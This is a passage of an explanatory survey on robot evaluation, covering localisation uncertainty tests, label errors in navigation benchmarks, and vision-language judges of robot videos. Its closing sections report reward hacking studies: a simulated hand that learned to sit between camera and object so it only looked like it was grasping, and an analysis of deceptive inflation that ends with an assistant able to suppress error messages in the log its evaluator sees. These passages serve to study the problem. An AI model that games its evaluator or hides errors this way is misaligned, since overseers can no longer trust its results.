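A single large value can be bad luck, so researchers average over many trials. If the errors are Gaussian and the robot's claims about its accuracy are correct, the average over 50 independent trials along a line falls between 0.65 and 1.43 in 95% of experiments. *Weak in the NEES?* (2018) calls a filter overconfident when its average is above the upper limit. An average below the lower limit means the robot is more accurate than it claims.

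The reference measurement has errors too. Suppose the robot and the tracker have independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 1 cm, and the robot reports its own standard deviation correctly. The squared difference between their measurements averages 2 cm². Dividing that by the robot's variance alone gives 2, which makes the robot look overconfident even though its reported uncertainty is correct. Dividing by the sum of the two variances gives the correct value of 1.

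Rønning and colleagues applied this kind of test to four programs that estimate a vehicle's motion from a laser scanner and motion sensors. Across 67 recordings, the reported variances were between 100 and 10 million times too small, so the standard deviations were about 10 to 3,000 times too small. In the worst case, in an urban tunnel, a program reported centimetre accuracy when its estimate was wrong by kilometres. They traced the problem to the way the programs treat each laser scan as containing more new information than it does. The reported uncertainty depended mostly on the program's settings and hardly on how well the scans fitted, so a vehicle could not use it to detect that its position estimate was wrong.

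Overconfidence also has other causes. According to *SNGR* (2026), a program that matches a sensor reading to the wrong landmark often reports a small uncertainty even though its error is large. In walking robots, errors often arise when a foot slips but the software treats it as fixed to the ground. *CoCo-InEKF* (Baumgartner, Müller and colleagues, 2026) trained a network to estimate how much the software should rely on each point of contact. On a two-legged robot, the reported uncertainty then matched the actual errors better than it did with the other methods tested.

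Passing the test doesn't make a robot useful. A robot could avoid overconfidence by always claiming an uncertainty of 1 m, even when its errors are 2 cm. Rønning and colleagues therefore recommend scores that also penalize unnecessary uncertainty. For a position along a line, one such score, with lower values being better, is

½ × (NEES + ln(claimed variance)) + 0.92.

A robot's reported uncertainty can be scored against its actual error with the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, where lower is better. If the error is 2 cm, a robot that reports a standard deviation of 2 cm scores 2.1, one that reports 2 mm scores 49, and one that reports 1 m scores 5.5 (with variances in cm²). *The SLAM Confidence Trap* (Sansoni and Tosetti, 2026) argues that researchers largely stopped testing reported uncertainty once benchmarks began to rank programs by the accuracy of their paths. The paper's evidence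 is mainly a history of the field and a count of terms in publications, which can't establish the cause, but such rankings give no credit for a realistic estimate of uncertainty.

NEES requires a reference, which a working robot usually lacks. *Kalman Filter Meets Subjective Logic* (2020) describes a filter that tests itself by comparing each new measurement with the value it predicted. If the differences are larger than its model allows for, the model is wrong somewhere. This test can detect a sensor that is noisier than assumed, but not a map that lies 30 cm too far east, because the position computed from the measurements shifts with the map and the predictions still match the measurements.

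Comparing two programs' estimates can also reveal overconfidence. Rønning and colleagues prove that if the estimates differ by more than their reported uncertainties allow, at least one program is overconfident, provided that the programs' errors are Gaussian, average zero and don't tend to go in opposite directions. In their example, two estimates consistently differ by 2 cm, while the programs report standard deviations of 1 mm and 2 mm. The squared difference is 80 times the sum of the reported variances, so at least one reported standard deviation must be too small, although the test can't show which. If the estimates agree, the test is inconclusive, because the programs may share an error, such as a wrong map.

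## Can a benchmark fail a robot that succeeded?

In *object-goal navigation*, a robot starts in an unfamiliar building and has to find any object of a named kind, such as a television. Unlike in point-goal navigation, the robot isn't given the target's coordinates, so it has to search the rooms, recognise a television, walk up to it and call stop. Researchers usually run the task in simulation, often inside 3D scans of real buildings.

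The simulator identifies a television only from labels that people attached to the objects in the scan. For each labelled object, the benchmark stores a set of *viewpoints*, floor positions near the object from which a robot can see it. When the robot calls stop, the software measures the walking distance to the nearest viewpoint of any object labelled "television". It records a success if that distance is below a limit.

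Benchmarks differ in how close a robot must stop to succeed. *Habitat Synthetic Scenes Dataset (HSSD-200)* (Khanna, Mao and colleagues, 2023) follows the rules of the 2022 Habitat Challenge, which require a stop within 0.1 m of a viewpoint. *HM3D-OVON* (Yokoyama, Ramrakhya and colleagues, 2024) defines success as stopping within 1 m of the object itself. It uses an object as a goal only if the object fills at least 5% of the robot's camera view from some position within that distance.

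The simulator has the robot's position and the shape of every surface, so it can calculate these distances exactly. But the geometry doesn't show which objects are televisions. If the person labelling the scan missed one, the scorer can't distinguish a robot that stops in front of it from one that stops at a bare wall.

### A television and a sink

In *Embodied Agents Take Control*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found cases where a benchmark failed a robot that had succeeded. They had 14 general-purpose AI models steer a simulated robot using ordinary images from one camera. The models could move forward 25 cm, turn, tilt the camera or stop, and they had no map or position sensor. Each model ran 100 trials on each of three object-goal tests. Two use HM3D, a collection of scanned buildings, and the third uses Matterport3D.

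In one HM3D trial, Claude Opus 5.5 had to find a television and stopped in front of one that had no label. The nearest labelled television was 11.3 m away, and the walk to its nearest viewpoint was 18 m, so the simulator recorded a failure.

In a Matterport3D trial, the same model had to find a sink. It stopped beside a kitchen island with the sink in view. The label was correct, but the accepted viewpoints were on other sides of the island. The nearest was a 1.61 m walk away and the limit was 1 m, so this trial also counted as a failure. Complete labels would have corrected the result of the television trial but not this one.

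Human volunteers ran into the same problems. For each test, one volunteer steered the robot through the same 100 trials and then estimated how often they had succeeded.

| Test | Within 0.1 m of a viewpoint | Within 0.25 m | Within 1 m | Volunteer's own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HM3D, version 1 | 43% | 79% | 85% | Over 95% |
| HM3D, version 2 | 55% | 77% | 89% | Over 95% |
| Matterport3D | 29% | 64% | 71% | Over 95% |

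Each row scores the same set of stops, so the rise from 43% to 85% in the first row comes entirely from the looser limit. With a limit of 0.1 m, the accepted circle around a single viewpoint is 20 cm wide, and a robot that moves 25 cm at a time can step over it. The volunteers' estimates are self-reports and may be generous. Still, people who can see the screen seem unlikely to miss the object in 71% of trials.

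### What share of failures comes from the labels?

In *PIRLNav*, Ramrakhya, Batra and colleagues (2023) examined 592 failed HM3D trials by hand. Their robot had learned from 77,000 human demonstrations and then by trial and error. In 27% of the failures, it reached an object of the right kind, but the object had no label. In another 9%, faults in the simulator's map of walkable floor blocked its path. The rest were mostly the robot's own mistakes, such as not climbing the stairs to another floor (21%) or not reacting to a goal in view (20%).

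The 27% is a share of failures, not of all trials. To convert it, suppose that the 592 trials are typical of the robot's failures and that none of its recorded successes are false. The robot's recorded success rate on the validation set was 70.4%, so 29.6% of trials were recorded as failures. Missing labels would then account for 0.27 × 29.6% ≈ 8% of all trials, and the true success rate would be about 78%. For a robot with a recorded success rate of 20%, the same 27% of failures would be about 22% of all trials.

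The share of failures also depends on how good the robot is. Suppose the labels cause the simulator to reject 20% of true successes, whichever robot achieves them, and never cause it to accept a failure. Over 100 trials, a strong robot and a weak one would score as follows:

| | True successes | Recorded successes | Recorded failures that were true successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong robot | 90 | 72 | 18 of 28 (64%) |
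| Weak robot | 30 | 24 | 6 of 76 (8%) |

The labels are equally bad in both rows, but they explain most of the strong robot's failures and very few of the weak robot's.

This may be partly why Zhou and colleagues found a much larger share than 27%. In one set of runs by Claude Opus 5.5, the target was visible in 39 of the 63 object-goal failures (62%). But the two figures measure different things, because Ramrakhya's team counted only trials in which the robot had gone to an unlabelled object, while the 39 also include trials in which it saw a labelled object from a rejected position. Half of the 63 failures also came from Matterport3D. An AI model did much of the sorting, and no one checked its work independently.

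Both analyses looked only at failures, so neither could find cases where a mislabeled object led the benchmark to count a robot's failure as a success.

### Counting a stop when the object is in view

Zhou and colleagues also report a second score that counts some of the rejected stops as successes. Claude Opus 5.5, running separately from the models that steered the robot, was given the name of the goal and up to three of the last images before the stop. A trial counted as a success if the model found an object of that kind in any image, and remained a failure if its answer was uncertain. Of the 953 stops it examined, it classified the goal as visible in 699, not visible in 129 and uncertain in 125.

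The table shows the success rate with the 1 m limit, followed by the rate after adding the stops with a visible goal.

| Who steered | HM3D, version 1 | HM3D, version 2 | Matterport3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 53% → 69% | 68% → 75% | 41% → 66% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% → 92% | 88% → 92% | 69% → 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 81% → 94% | 91% → 95% | 66% → 89% |
| Human volunteers | 85% → 97% | 89% → 93% | 71% → 85% |

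Across all 14 models, the score rose by 11 to 20 points on the first HM3D test, 4 to 18 on the second and 19 to 28 on Matterport3D.

These increases probably overstate the number of true successes that the simulator rejected. The visibility rule has no maximum distance, so a robot passes if it stops in a doorway facing a television at the far end of the room, even though it was told to walk up to the television. The robot may also have moved away after capturing the image that showed the object. The researchers acknowledge that seeing the target doesn't prove that the robot approached it, and they present the score as a supplementary measure of whether the robot found the target.

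The rule can only turn failures into successes, so it cannot correct a false success. It also uses Claude Opus 5.5 to judge trials that the same model steered. If the model mistakes a computer monitor for a television during the search, it may well make the same mistake when judging the trial.

### Checking labels in both directions

In *STOPWATCH*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) compared the scenes' labels with rendered images to look for two kinds of error. If a goal object has no label, a correct stop counts as a failure, and if an object has the wrong name, stopping at something other than the goal can count as a success.

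They also found that scenes use different names for the same thing. A robot asked for a couch could fail because the couch was labelled "sofa", and a picture labelled "painting" did not count as a picture. Yokoyama and colleagues list stopping at the wrong object as one of the most consistent causes of failure in their own tests, but some of those objects may have been correct and labelled with a different name.

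Liu's team made three changes:

- They merged 2,408 names into 540 classes and accepted any object in the goal's class.
- Where they found repeated label errors for one kind of object in one scene, they dropped every trial with that goal in that scene.
- They required the robot to stop within 0.25 m of a viewpoint from which the goal fills more than 5% of the image.

Each change involves a judgment. Merging object names, for example, requires deciding which objects are the same kind of thing. Ramrakhya's team counted going to an armchair instead of a sofa as the robot's mistake, but it would be a success if one class covered both.

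Dropping trials changes the test. On the part of the HM3D-OVON benchmark that has kinds of goal not used in training, 2,309 of 3,000 trials remained after cleaning. On a Matterport3D test with 21 kinds of object, 1,078 of 2,195 remained, which is less than half. Some of the dropped trials had no usable viewpoint that the robot could reach.

If the dropped trials are harder than the rest, the score goes up even if every remaining verdict stays the same. Suppose a robot truly succeeds in 80% of the trials that remain and 40% of those dropped, perhaps because small objects are harder both to label and to find. If a quarter of the trials are dropped, the robot's true success rate on the full test is 70%, but its score on the cleaned test is 80%.

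The problem also occurs in scenes that designers build from separate 3D models. In the HSSD-200 scenes, annotators checked the category of each model, which should be easier than labelling objects in a continuous scan. But when Liu and colleagues cleaned a test with six kinds of object in those scenes, they dropped 27% of its trials.

The third change, a new rule about where the robot has to stop, can lower a score. On a six-object HM3D test, the success rate of the navigation program Uni-NaVid fell from 62.5% to 49.0%, moving it from fourth to last among the six systems compared. At least 9 of those 13.5 points must come from the stopping rule. Accepting more names can't lower a score, and dropping 95 of the 1,000 trials would have lowered Uni-NaVid's only to 58.6%, even if it had succeeded in all 95.

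Liu's system scored almost the same on that test before and after the changes (83.0% and 83.6%). It had learned from demonstrations that end within 15 cm of a viewpoint beside the goal, so the new rule suits it. Requiring a clear view from nearby is reasonable, but the rule would be more convincing if it came from a team whose own system wasn't in the comparison.

The program that generated those demonstrations shows how much the scoring rules matter. It uses the simulator's labels to identify goals, so it doesn't have to recognise anything. On HM3D-OVON goals of kinds not used in training, it succeeded in 96% of the cleaned trials under the new rules, but in 72% of the full set under the original rules. A program that used the original labels would presumably score higher than 72% on the original test, because this one heads for any object that Liu's merged classes accept, including ones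 that the original rules reject.

Some runs still count as failures under better labels. Liu's team describes one trial in which another navigation program, LightNav-0, came within 2 cm of an accepted viewpoint for a kitchen cabinet, kept going and stopped 9.2 m away.

### Do label errors hurt strong robots more?

If missing labels cause the simulator to reject a fixed share of correct stops, a strong robot should lose more points than a weak one because it reaches the right object more often. Both should lose the same fraction of their true score. In the earlier formula for a yes-or-no judge, missing labels lower the true positive rate.

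Liu and colleagues report scores that mostly fit this pattern for HM3D-OVON goals of kinds not used in training:

| System | Original score | Corrected score | Points gained | Corrected ÷ original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgRL | 21.0% | 26.0% | 5.0 | 1.24 |
| Nav-R² | 27.4% | 34.0% | 6.6 | 1.24 |
| Uni-NaVid | 32.1% | 41.0% | 8.9 | 1.28 |
| VLFM | 39.0% | 52.8% | 13.8 | 1.35 |
| LightNav-0 | 47.5% | 60.8% | 13.3 | 1.28 |
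| Liu's system | 53.9% | 69.6% | 15.7 | 1.29 |
| Liu's system, given the correct objects and distances | 72.6% | 91.6% | 19.0 | 1.26 |

The strongest system gained almost four times as many points as the weakest, but the ratios are similar and don't rise steadily with the original score. The order of the systems stays the same. On the kinds of goals the robots had seen in training, the ratio was lowest for the strongest system, at 1.17, compared with 1.28 to 1.35 for the others. So strong robots seem to lose more points, as Liu's team argues, but there is no sign that they lose a larger fraction of their score.

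The visibility scores from Zhou and colleagues show a different pattern, with strong models gaining no more points than weak ones. On the first HM3D test, GPT-5.6 Luna gained 16 points and GPT-6 Astra gained 13. This may be because weaker models more often stop too far from an object they can see, which the visibility rule counts as a success. But those gains account for 16 of Luna's 47 recorded failures and 13 of Astra's 19, so an engineer using the failure logs to decide what to fix would find a larger share of disputed verdicts in Astra's.

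Neither comparison isolates the effect of the labels, because Liu's team also changed the trials and the stopping rule, and Zhou's team dropped the distance requirement. A cleaner test would rescore the same recorded stops with corrected labels and change nothing else.

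## How reliably can success be judged from video?

The scanned buildings used in navigation tests come with labels, though flawed ones. A video of a robot arm usually has no labels, so somebody has to watch it and decide whether the robot carried out its instruction.

When a vision-language model does the watching, software picks frames from the recording and sends them to the model with the instruction, such as "put the ring on the peg", and asks whether the robot succeeded. One part of the model turns each frame into numbers, which a language network then processes together with the words. Some judges write out their reasoning and end with a verdict. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, describes a judge that returns a probability instead. The network scores "true" and "false" as possible next words, and if those scores are z₁ and z₀, then, leaving aside a small correction,

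probability of success = e^z₁ / (e^z₁ + e^z₀).

If "true" scores 2 higher than "false", the probability of "true" is 88%. The judge records a success when this probability is above a threshold, here 50%.

The model usually gets only a sample of the recording. If it gets 32 evenly spaced frames from a one-minute video, they are almost two seconds apart, which is long enough for a cup to tip over and spill between one frame and the next.

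### Thirteen judges and fourteen sources

FailBench, which Navasardyan and colleagues built to compare such judges, contains 2,197 attempts, 1,176 of them failures. The attempts come from 14 public sources, twelve with physical robots and two in simulation. About three quarters of the failures were unintended. In most of the others, someone caused the failure on purpose or altered the record of a success.

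The table gives the balanced accuracy of five of the 13 judges. The average leaves out one source that contains only failures.

| Judge | Average | Deliberate mistakes (RoboFAC) | Policies tested in seven labs (RoboArena) | Contact-rich assembly (REASSEMBLE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
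| Guardian | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| RoboFAC-7B | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The same judge can be nearly always right on videos from one source and close to chance on videos from another, so its accuracy on one source is weak evidence of its accuracy on the next.

Five judges, including Guardian and RoboFAC-7B, were trained specifically to detect robot failures. All five scored below the general-purpose models they started from, though two did so by 0.003 or less. Guardian beat its starting model on the two sources its developers had released, but on the other eleven it averaged 0.596, compared with the starting model's 0.639.

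A model that barely distinguishes success from failure can still score high accuracy if most of the test videos show failures. RoboFAC-7B has a reported accuracy of 80.6% on its developers' test, which had 960 failures and 244 successes, but a program that always answers "failure" would score 79.7%. In FailBench, RoboFAC-7B labelled all 30 failures from the RoboFAC source as failures, but also 28 of the 30 successes, which gives a balanced accuracy of ½ × (30/30 + 2/30) = 0.53.

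FailBench's labels come from the people who made each source. Navasardyan's team inspected about a quarter of the attempts and replaced those with wrong or ambiguous labels. For several sources, they also left out attempts rated as partly successful, which probably makes the test easier than judging attempts in ordinary use. One source labels individual frames instead of outcomes, and the team counted an attempt as a failure if any frame showed an anomaly. An operator who drops a cup and then puts it in the right place may still have succeeded, so this rule could cause a judge's correct answer to be marked wrong.

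Every attempt in FailBench involves an arm with a two-fingered gripper at a table, so the results may not apply to walking robots or robots with hands. The judges also had no force or sound recordings, although four of the sources include them.

### Why contact is hard to see

In the assembly recordings, people used a robot arm to fit small parts onto a task board and remove them. The 13 judges averaged 0.52, and the best scored 0.60. With only 124 attempts, the 95% margin of error on that best score is about ±9 points, so it is barely distinguishable from guessing.

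Success often depends on a very small detail. If an image is 640 pixels wide and shows 1 m of table, each pixel covers about 1.6 mm. A peg that stops 2 mm short of full insertion then differs from a fully inserted one by only about one pixel. By contrast, an object placed in a bowl 20 cm from the right one is off by 128 pixels. The gripper also tends to cover the place where it touches the object, and a single camera measures depth poorly.

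Navasardyan and colleagues based this explanation on a small share of the errors. They did not sort the whole collection by type of failure, so they present the explanation as an impression rather than a measurement. The explanation fits the scores, but the assembly recordings may be hard for other reasons too. The source splits long recordings into single actions, and its types of failure include "align" and "lift". A judge without knowledge of the task board may be unable to identify a finished alignment, and the researchers also suggest this missing knowledge as a possible cause.

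Extra cameras help only if the judge uses their views. In one attempt to put grapes in a box, the gripper never closed. In the first camera's view, the grapes seem to be between its fingers, but the other two views show them still on the table. Gemma, the judge, received all three views and classified the attempt as a success. The images contained enough information to reject the attempt, so the error came from how Gemma combined them.

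### When the judge is unsure

Gemma's written reasoning suggests that it treats success as the default. One trace includes the question of whether a toy was in a drawer or just at its opening, leaves it unresolved, and ends with a verdict of success. In another case, a robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, but the trace describes the apple as clearly visible inside the bowl. Gemma also judged a bolt to be inserted after the robot had carried it to the hole and turned it halfway.

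Those examples come from an informal reading of one model's reasoning. In the small source that contains only failures, Gemini 3 Flash recognised 12 of the 30, Gemma recognised 22 and RoboFAC-7B recognised all of them. Some judges clearly lean towards reporting success, but others lean just as strongly towards reporting failure.

Gemma wrote an average of 1,868 characters when it was wrong and 1,464 when it was right. Navasardyan and colleagues infer that more reasoning doesn't correct the bias. The lengths alone can't establish that, because a hard case could cause both the long reasoning and the wrong answer. Running the same model on the same recordings with different length limits would test this directly.

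Combining judges didn't solve the problem either. The majority vote raised the overall score by about two points but reached only 0.55 on assembly, and it cost roughly three times as much.

Cropping the video worked a little better. A model is given four frames and the instruction, but not the outcome, and draws a rectangle around the region that should show whether the robot succeeded. Software then crops the fixed-camera video to that rectangle and passes it to the judge. With Gemini 3 Flash in both roles, the average rose from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 verdicts and made 160 correct ones wrong, a net gain of 63 out of 2,166. It raised the score on one simulated source by nearly 11 points but lowered it on two others by 4 points or more. The score on assembly rose only from 0.567 to 0.591.

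Blacking out everything outside the rectangle while keeping the frame at full size worked almost as well as cropping, but enlarging the cropped region did worse. Cropping therefore seems to help by removing distractions rather than by making the contact easier to see.

Another approach is to score progress instead of the final outcome. *PRM-as-a-Judge* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,800 pairs of moments, each pair from a single recording, asking whether the later moment was closer to or further from the goal. Several models trained on robot recordings beat the general-purpose ones, especially on the smallest changes.

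That looks like the opposite of FailBench's result for specialists, but the tasks differ. Ji's team removed ambiguous stretches, and their judges could compare two views of the same scene. It is also easier to notice that a peg has moved down than to decide whether it has moved down far enough.

### Familiar robots and unfamiliar ones

The best published figures for a video judge come from settings close to its training data. Chen trained RoboJev on 52,598 recordings and tested it on two sets of attempts with known outcomes. One has 268 attempts by the SO-101, a low-cost arm that also appears in the training data. The other has 459 attempts from laboratories and robots excluded from the robot-specific training.

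Chen also reports the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure, counting a tie as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. If a judge gives every success a probability of 0.4 and every failure 0.1, its AUROC is 1, but with a threshold of 0.5 it labels them all failures and its balanced accuracy is 0.5.

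| Judge | Frames from main camera | SO-101: balanced accuracy | SO-101: AUROC | Unseen labs and robots: balanced accuracy | Unseen labs and robots: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | 10 | 95.2% | 0.993 | 78.2% | 0.890 |
| RoboJev's starting model | 10 | 88.1% | 0.979 | 79.4% | 0.900 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 93.3% | 0.987 | 77.8% | 0.862 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | 92.8% | 0.989 | 79.1% | 0.865 |
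| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 91.9% | 0.978 | 73.9% | 0.861 |

These are the developer's own figures, and Chen had looked at the test sets while building the judge. The two models given ten frames also received the final image from any additional camera, so their comparison with the other three is uneven. Still, every judge in the table scores 8 to 18 points lower on the unfamiliar set.

The RoboJev and FailBench results are consistent. A judge can be right 95% of the time when it was trained on the robot, the cameras and most of the tasks, and about 78% of the time elsewhere, which is almost exactly FailBench's best average. RoboJev's robot-specific training raised its score by 7 points on the familiar arm but did not help on the others. Even on the SO-101, it scored 92.5% on two tasks absent from that training, while both GPT models scored 96.3%, a difference of only three attempts out of 80.

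FailBench's panel did not include the strongest models of late 2026, and Chen's table partly fills that gap. Both papers appear to take their clips of unfamiliar robots from the same collection. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.83 on FailBench's selection of 120 clips, and the newer models scored 0.74 to 0.79 on Chen's 459. The selections differ, since FailBench removed partial successes, duplicate wrist-camera clips and a robot with a moving camera, but these scores give no sign that newer models have solved the problem. Neither paper tested the newer models on the assembly recordings.

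The papers also share a source for the SO-101, but their scores on it differ widely. FailBench's best judge reached 0.78, while GPT-6 Astra reached 93.3% in Chen's test. Newer models probably explain part of the gap, and the choice of attempts may explain another part. FailBench used only attempts by the most successful policy, while Chen's set includes attempts by seven policies. When a weak policy never reaches the object, the failure is easy to see.

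On the unfamiliar robots, RoboJev's probabilities were often too low, so it erred towards predicting failure. A lower threshold would correct some of those verdicts, but probably not many. If the scores of successes and failures followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.890 would allow a balanced accuracy of about 81% at the best threshold, compared with the 78.2% RoboJev achieved.

An even narrower judge can be good enough to replace a person for routine tests. In *AutoEval*, Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025) built stations that test policies on a robot arm around the clock, with a fixed camera and constant lighting. The judge is a vision-language model that answers one simple question about the final image, such as whether the drawer is open. The team fine-tuned it for each scene on about 1,000 images, which took less than ten minutes to collect.

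Over five tasks and six policies, AutoEval's success rates had an average correlation of 0.942 with those from trials that people ran and scored. This is good evidence that AutoEval ranks policies correctly. It is weaker evidence that the rates are accurate, because a judge that halves every difference between policies could still have a correlation of 1. The two sets of rates also come from separate trials, so comparing them can't show whether individual verdicts were correct.

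Zhou's team examined 50 trials in which the robot had to put a toy eggplant in a sink. The judge wrongly counted three as successes, which the paper links to failures in resetting the scene. If the eggplant is still in the sink from the previous trial, a judge that sees only the final image can describe the scene correctly and still count a success when the robot has done nothing.

### Judging a video of something that never happened

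With a learned world model, the evaluator watches a predicted outcome. In the *DreamTrue* test, two world models generated videos from 240 command sequences that policies had already carried out in a simulator. Human raters judged the videos by majority vote, without knowing which world model or policy each one came from.

| World model | Failures rated as successes (of 144) | Successes rated as failures (of 96) | Bias in success rate |
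|---|---|---|---|
| Ctrl-World (baseline) | 26 | 13 | +5.4 points |
| DreamTrue | 12 | 11 | +0.4 points |

The bias is the difference between the counts of the two kinds of error, divided by the number of trials, so for the baseline it is (26 − 13)/240 = 5.4%. DreamTrue's errors almost cancel, so its bias is close to zero, but 23 of its 240 verdicts were wrong.

The baseline turned 18% of failures into successes and 14% of successes into failures. Both rates were higher than the straight line fitted to its success rates implied.

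World models learn mostly from recordings of successful trials, which include few missed grasps. When the commands close the gripper beside an object and then lift the gripper, the predicted video may show the object rising too. A rater who reads that video correctly will record a false success. The evaluator's estimate depends on both the predicted video and the rater's reading of it, and a more careful rater improves only the reading. Navasardyan and colleagues mention a project that measured its judge's balanced accuracy at 0.89 on ordinary robot data and then used the judge on generated videos. The 0.89 doesn't account for errors in the generated videos.

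In DreamTrue's test, the policies had chosen their commands based on simulator images, not the generated video. If a policy acts on generated video, frames that falsely show a successful grasp can also change what it does next. The test doesn't measure that effect.

### What a person can see

An operator next to the robot can look behind the gripper, tug at a peg to check whether it is seated, or hold a ruler against a drawer. People scoring trials for comparison with AutoEval, for example, had to decide whether a drawer was open by at least 1.5 cm. A remote viewer has only the camera's view and can't inspect the scene again after it has changed.

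In Chen's work, one person labelled 200 videos, each from a different public collection of robot tests, and could not tell in 65 of them whether the robot had succeeded. RoboJev was right on 93.3% of the other 135. If it were right on half of the unclear ones, its accuracy over all 200 would be about 79%. A second labeller might have found different videos unclear, and Chen did not measure how far two people would agree.

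How reliably success can be judged from video depends largely on where the camera is. A camera on the robot's wrist shows the fingers up close but may not show the object or its destination, and Chen lists wrist-camera tasks among those that remain hard to judge. A fixed outside camera usually shows the whole table, so the point of contact takes up only a few dozen pixels.

An evaluator who is on site can still be biased. Someone who has spent months on a new policy may be more willing to count a trial as a success when a cup lands on the edge of a plate. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) guard against this in *RoboArena* by hiding which policy is running. An evaluator sets up a scene, writes an instruction and runs two unnamed policies one after the other from nearly the same starting position. The evaluator then gives each a progress score from 0 to 100, says which was better and explains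 why.

Evaluators often gave both policies the same progress score but still preferred one, for instance because it moved faster or more confidently. Preferences therefore don't measure success alone, and a ranking based on them can differ from one based on success rates. Atreya and colleagues recommend reporting both.

RoboArena's 612 comparisons ranked seven policies more accurately than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks. Accuracy was measured against a ranking based on 4,284 trials, in which evaluators scored all seven policies on every task from the comparisons. This favours the comparisons somewhat, because both rankings used the same tasks and evaluators. *RoboColosseum* (2026) adds that RoboArena used only one type of robot and that its open design makes it hard to vary one factor at a time. Isolating the effect of camera angle on a policy, for example, would be difficult.

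Neither RoboArena nor AutoEval can show how often people are wrong, because both use human scores as the reference. A common substitute is to have several people judge the same trials and measure how often they agree. In another part of DreamTrue's evaluation, three raters checked 960 generated videos for visible defects, such as an object that vanishes or floats. Pairs of raters agreed 89.7% of the time on whether a video had any defect.

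Some of that agreement is luck, so researchers often report *Fleiss' kappa*:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Here chance agreement is about 53%, which gives a kappa of 0.78. For defects in the robot's body, the raters agreed 99.7% of the time, but kappa was only 0.44. These defects were so rare that raters assigning them at random, at the same low rate, would have agreed 99.4% of the time.

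Kappa doesn't correct for errors that raters share, so if the camera angle makes a missed grasp look firm, all three raters can agree on the wrong label.

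## What happens when a robot is trained on the evaluator's view?

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot hand trained to grasp objects while a person judged its attempts from video. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, where it only appeared to be holding the object.

The robot started with random movements. From time to time, the person watched two short clips and chose the one closer to the goal. Software used these choices to build a *reward model*, which predicts how good a behaviour will look to the person. The robot then practised using *reinforcement learning*, which makes actions more likely if they lead to a higher reward. As the robot improved, the person compared more clips, selected from those for which the reward model's predictions were least certain.

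With this method, a person watches very little of the robot's practice. OpenAI's simulated robot learned a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, while the robot practised for about 70 simulated hours. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues) reports solving tasks with feedback on less than 1% of the robot's experience. The reward model scores the rest, so if the person mistakes a hand in front of an object for a grasp, the reward model can repeat that error throughout the unwatched practice. More comparisons from the same camera don't help, because a real grasp and a hand in front of the object still look alike.

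OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. The evaluator could then tell whether the hand was grasping the object or was only in front of it, as correct scoring requires.

### Why training amplifies a misjudgment

An evaluator that counts one in twenty missed grasps as successful has little effect on a robot's score. Training the robot on the same evaluator's judgements is much riskier, because training makes rewarded behaviour more common, including misses that look like grasps.

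Suppose an untrained hand grasps the object in 10% of trials, stops in front of it in 5% and visibly misses in 85%. The evaluator rewards the first two outcomes because both look like grasps. If training makes rewarded trials 10 times as common relative to unrewarded ones, the three outcomes occur in the proportions 100 : 50 : 85. The table also shows the result for a factor of 1,000.

| | True grasps | Hand in front of object | Visible misses | Evaluator's score | Share of failures that the evaluator passes |
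|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 5% | 85% | 15% | 6% |
| Factor of 10 | 43% | 21% | 36% | 64% | 37% |
| Factor of 1,000 | 66% | 33% | 1% | 99% | 98% |

Fake grasps increase as fast as true successes during training, and by the end the evaluator passes almost every remaining failure. The training still seems to be working because the true success rate rises throughout. The evaluator's false positive rate was 6% before training, so someone who measured it then might reasonably have trusted the evaluator.

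In this calculation, true grasps stay twice as common as fake ones because both earn the same reward. Real training also favours behaviour that is easy to find and repeat. Placing a hand in front of an object takes less precision than closing the fingers on it, so fake grasps could become more common than true ones.

### True return and apparent return

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people train a policy on their own judgments but see only part of what it does.

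As before, D(h) is the data that the evaluator receives from a trial with history h. The *true return* G(h) is the total reward the evaluator would give after seeing everything. Since the evaluator sees only D(h), Lang and colleagues assume a belief B(h′ | D(h)), which assigns a probability to each history h′ given the data. The *apparent return* is the average true return under this belief:

apparent return of h = Σ B(h′ | D(h)) × G(h′), summed over all histories h′.

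The evaluator compares two trials and tends to choose the one with the higher apparent return. If the apparent returns differ by Δ, the probability of that choice is 1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ)), where a larger β means a more consistent evaluator. If comparisons are unlimited and the same history always produces the same data, the reward model learns the apparent return up to a constant. Training therefore maximizes the average apparent return instead of the average true return.

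The evaluator can be wrong about a trial in either direction:

overestimation = max(0, apparent return − true return)

underestimation = max(0, true return − apparent return).

Lang and colleagues use the averages of these errors to define two ways in which a policy can be worse than a reference policy:

- *Deceptive inflation* means that the policy has a higher apparent return than the reference and a higher average overestimation.
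- *Overjustification* means that the policy has a lower true return than the reference and a lower average underestimation. The policy gives up something of value to avoid looking worse than it is.

A robot that holds every cup up to the camera for ten seconds before putting it away would be overjustifying if the lost time outweighed the value of the proof.

### An assistant that hides its errors

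The main example is a software assistant that installs graphics card drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a package that needs those drivers. The evaluator sees only a log. The assistant can run the CUDA installation normally or add an option that suppresses error messages.

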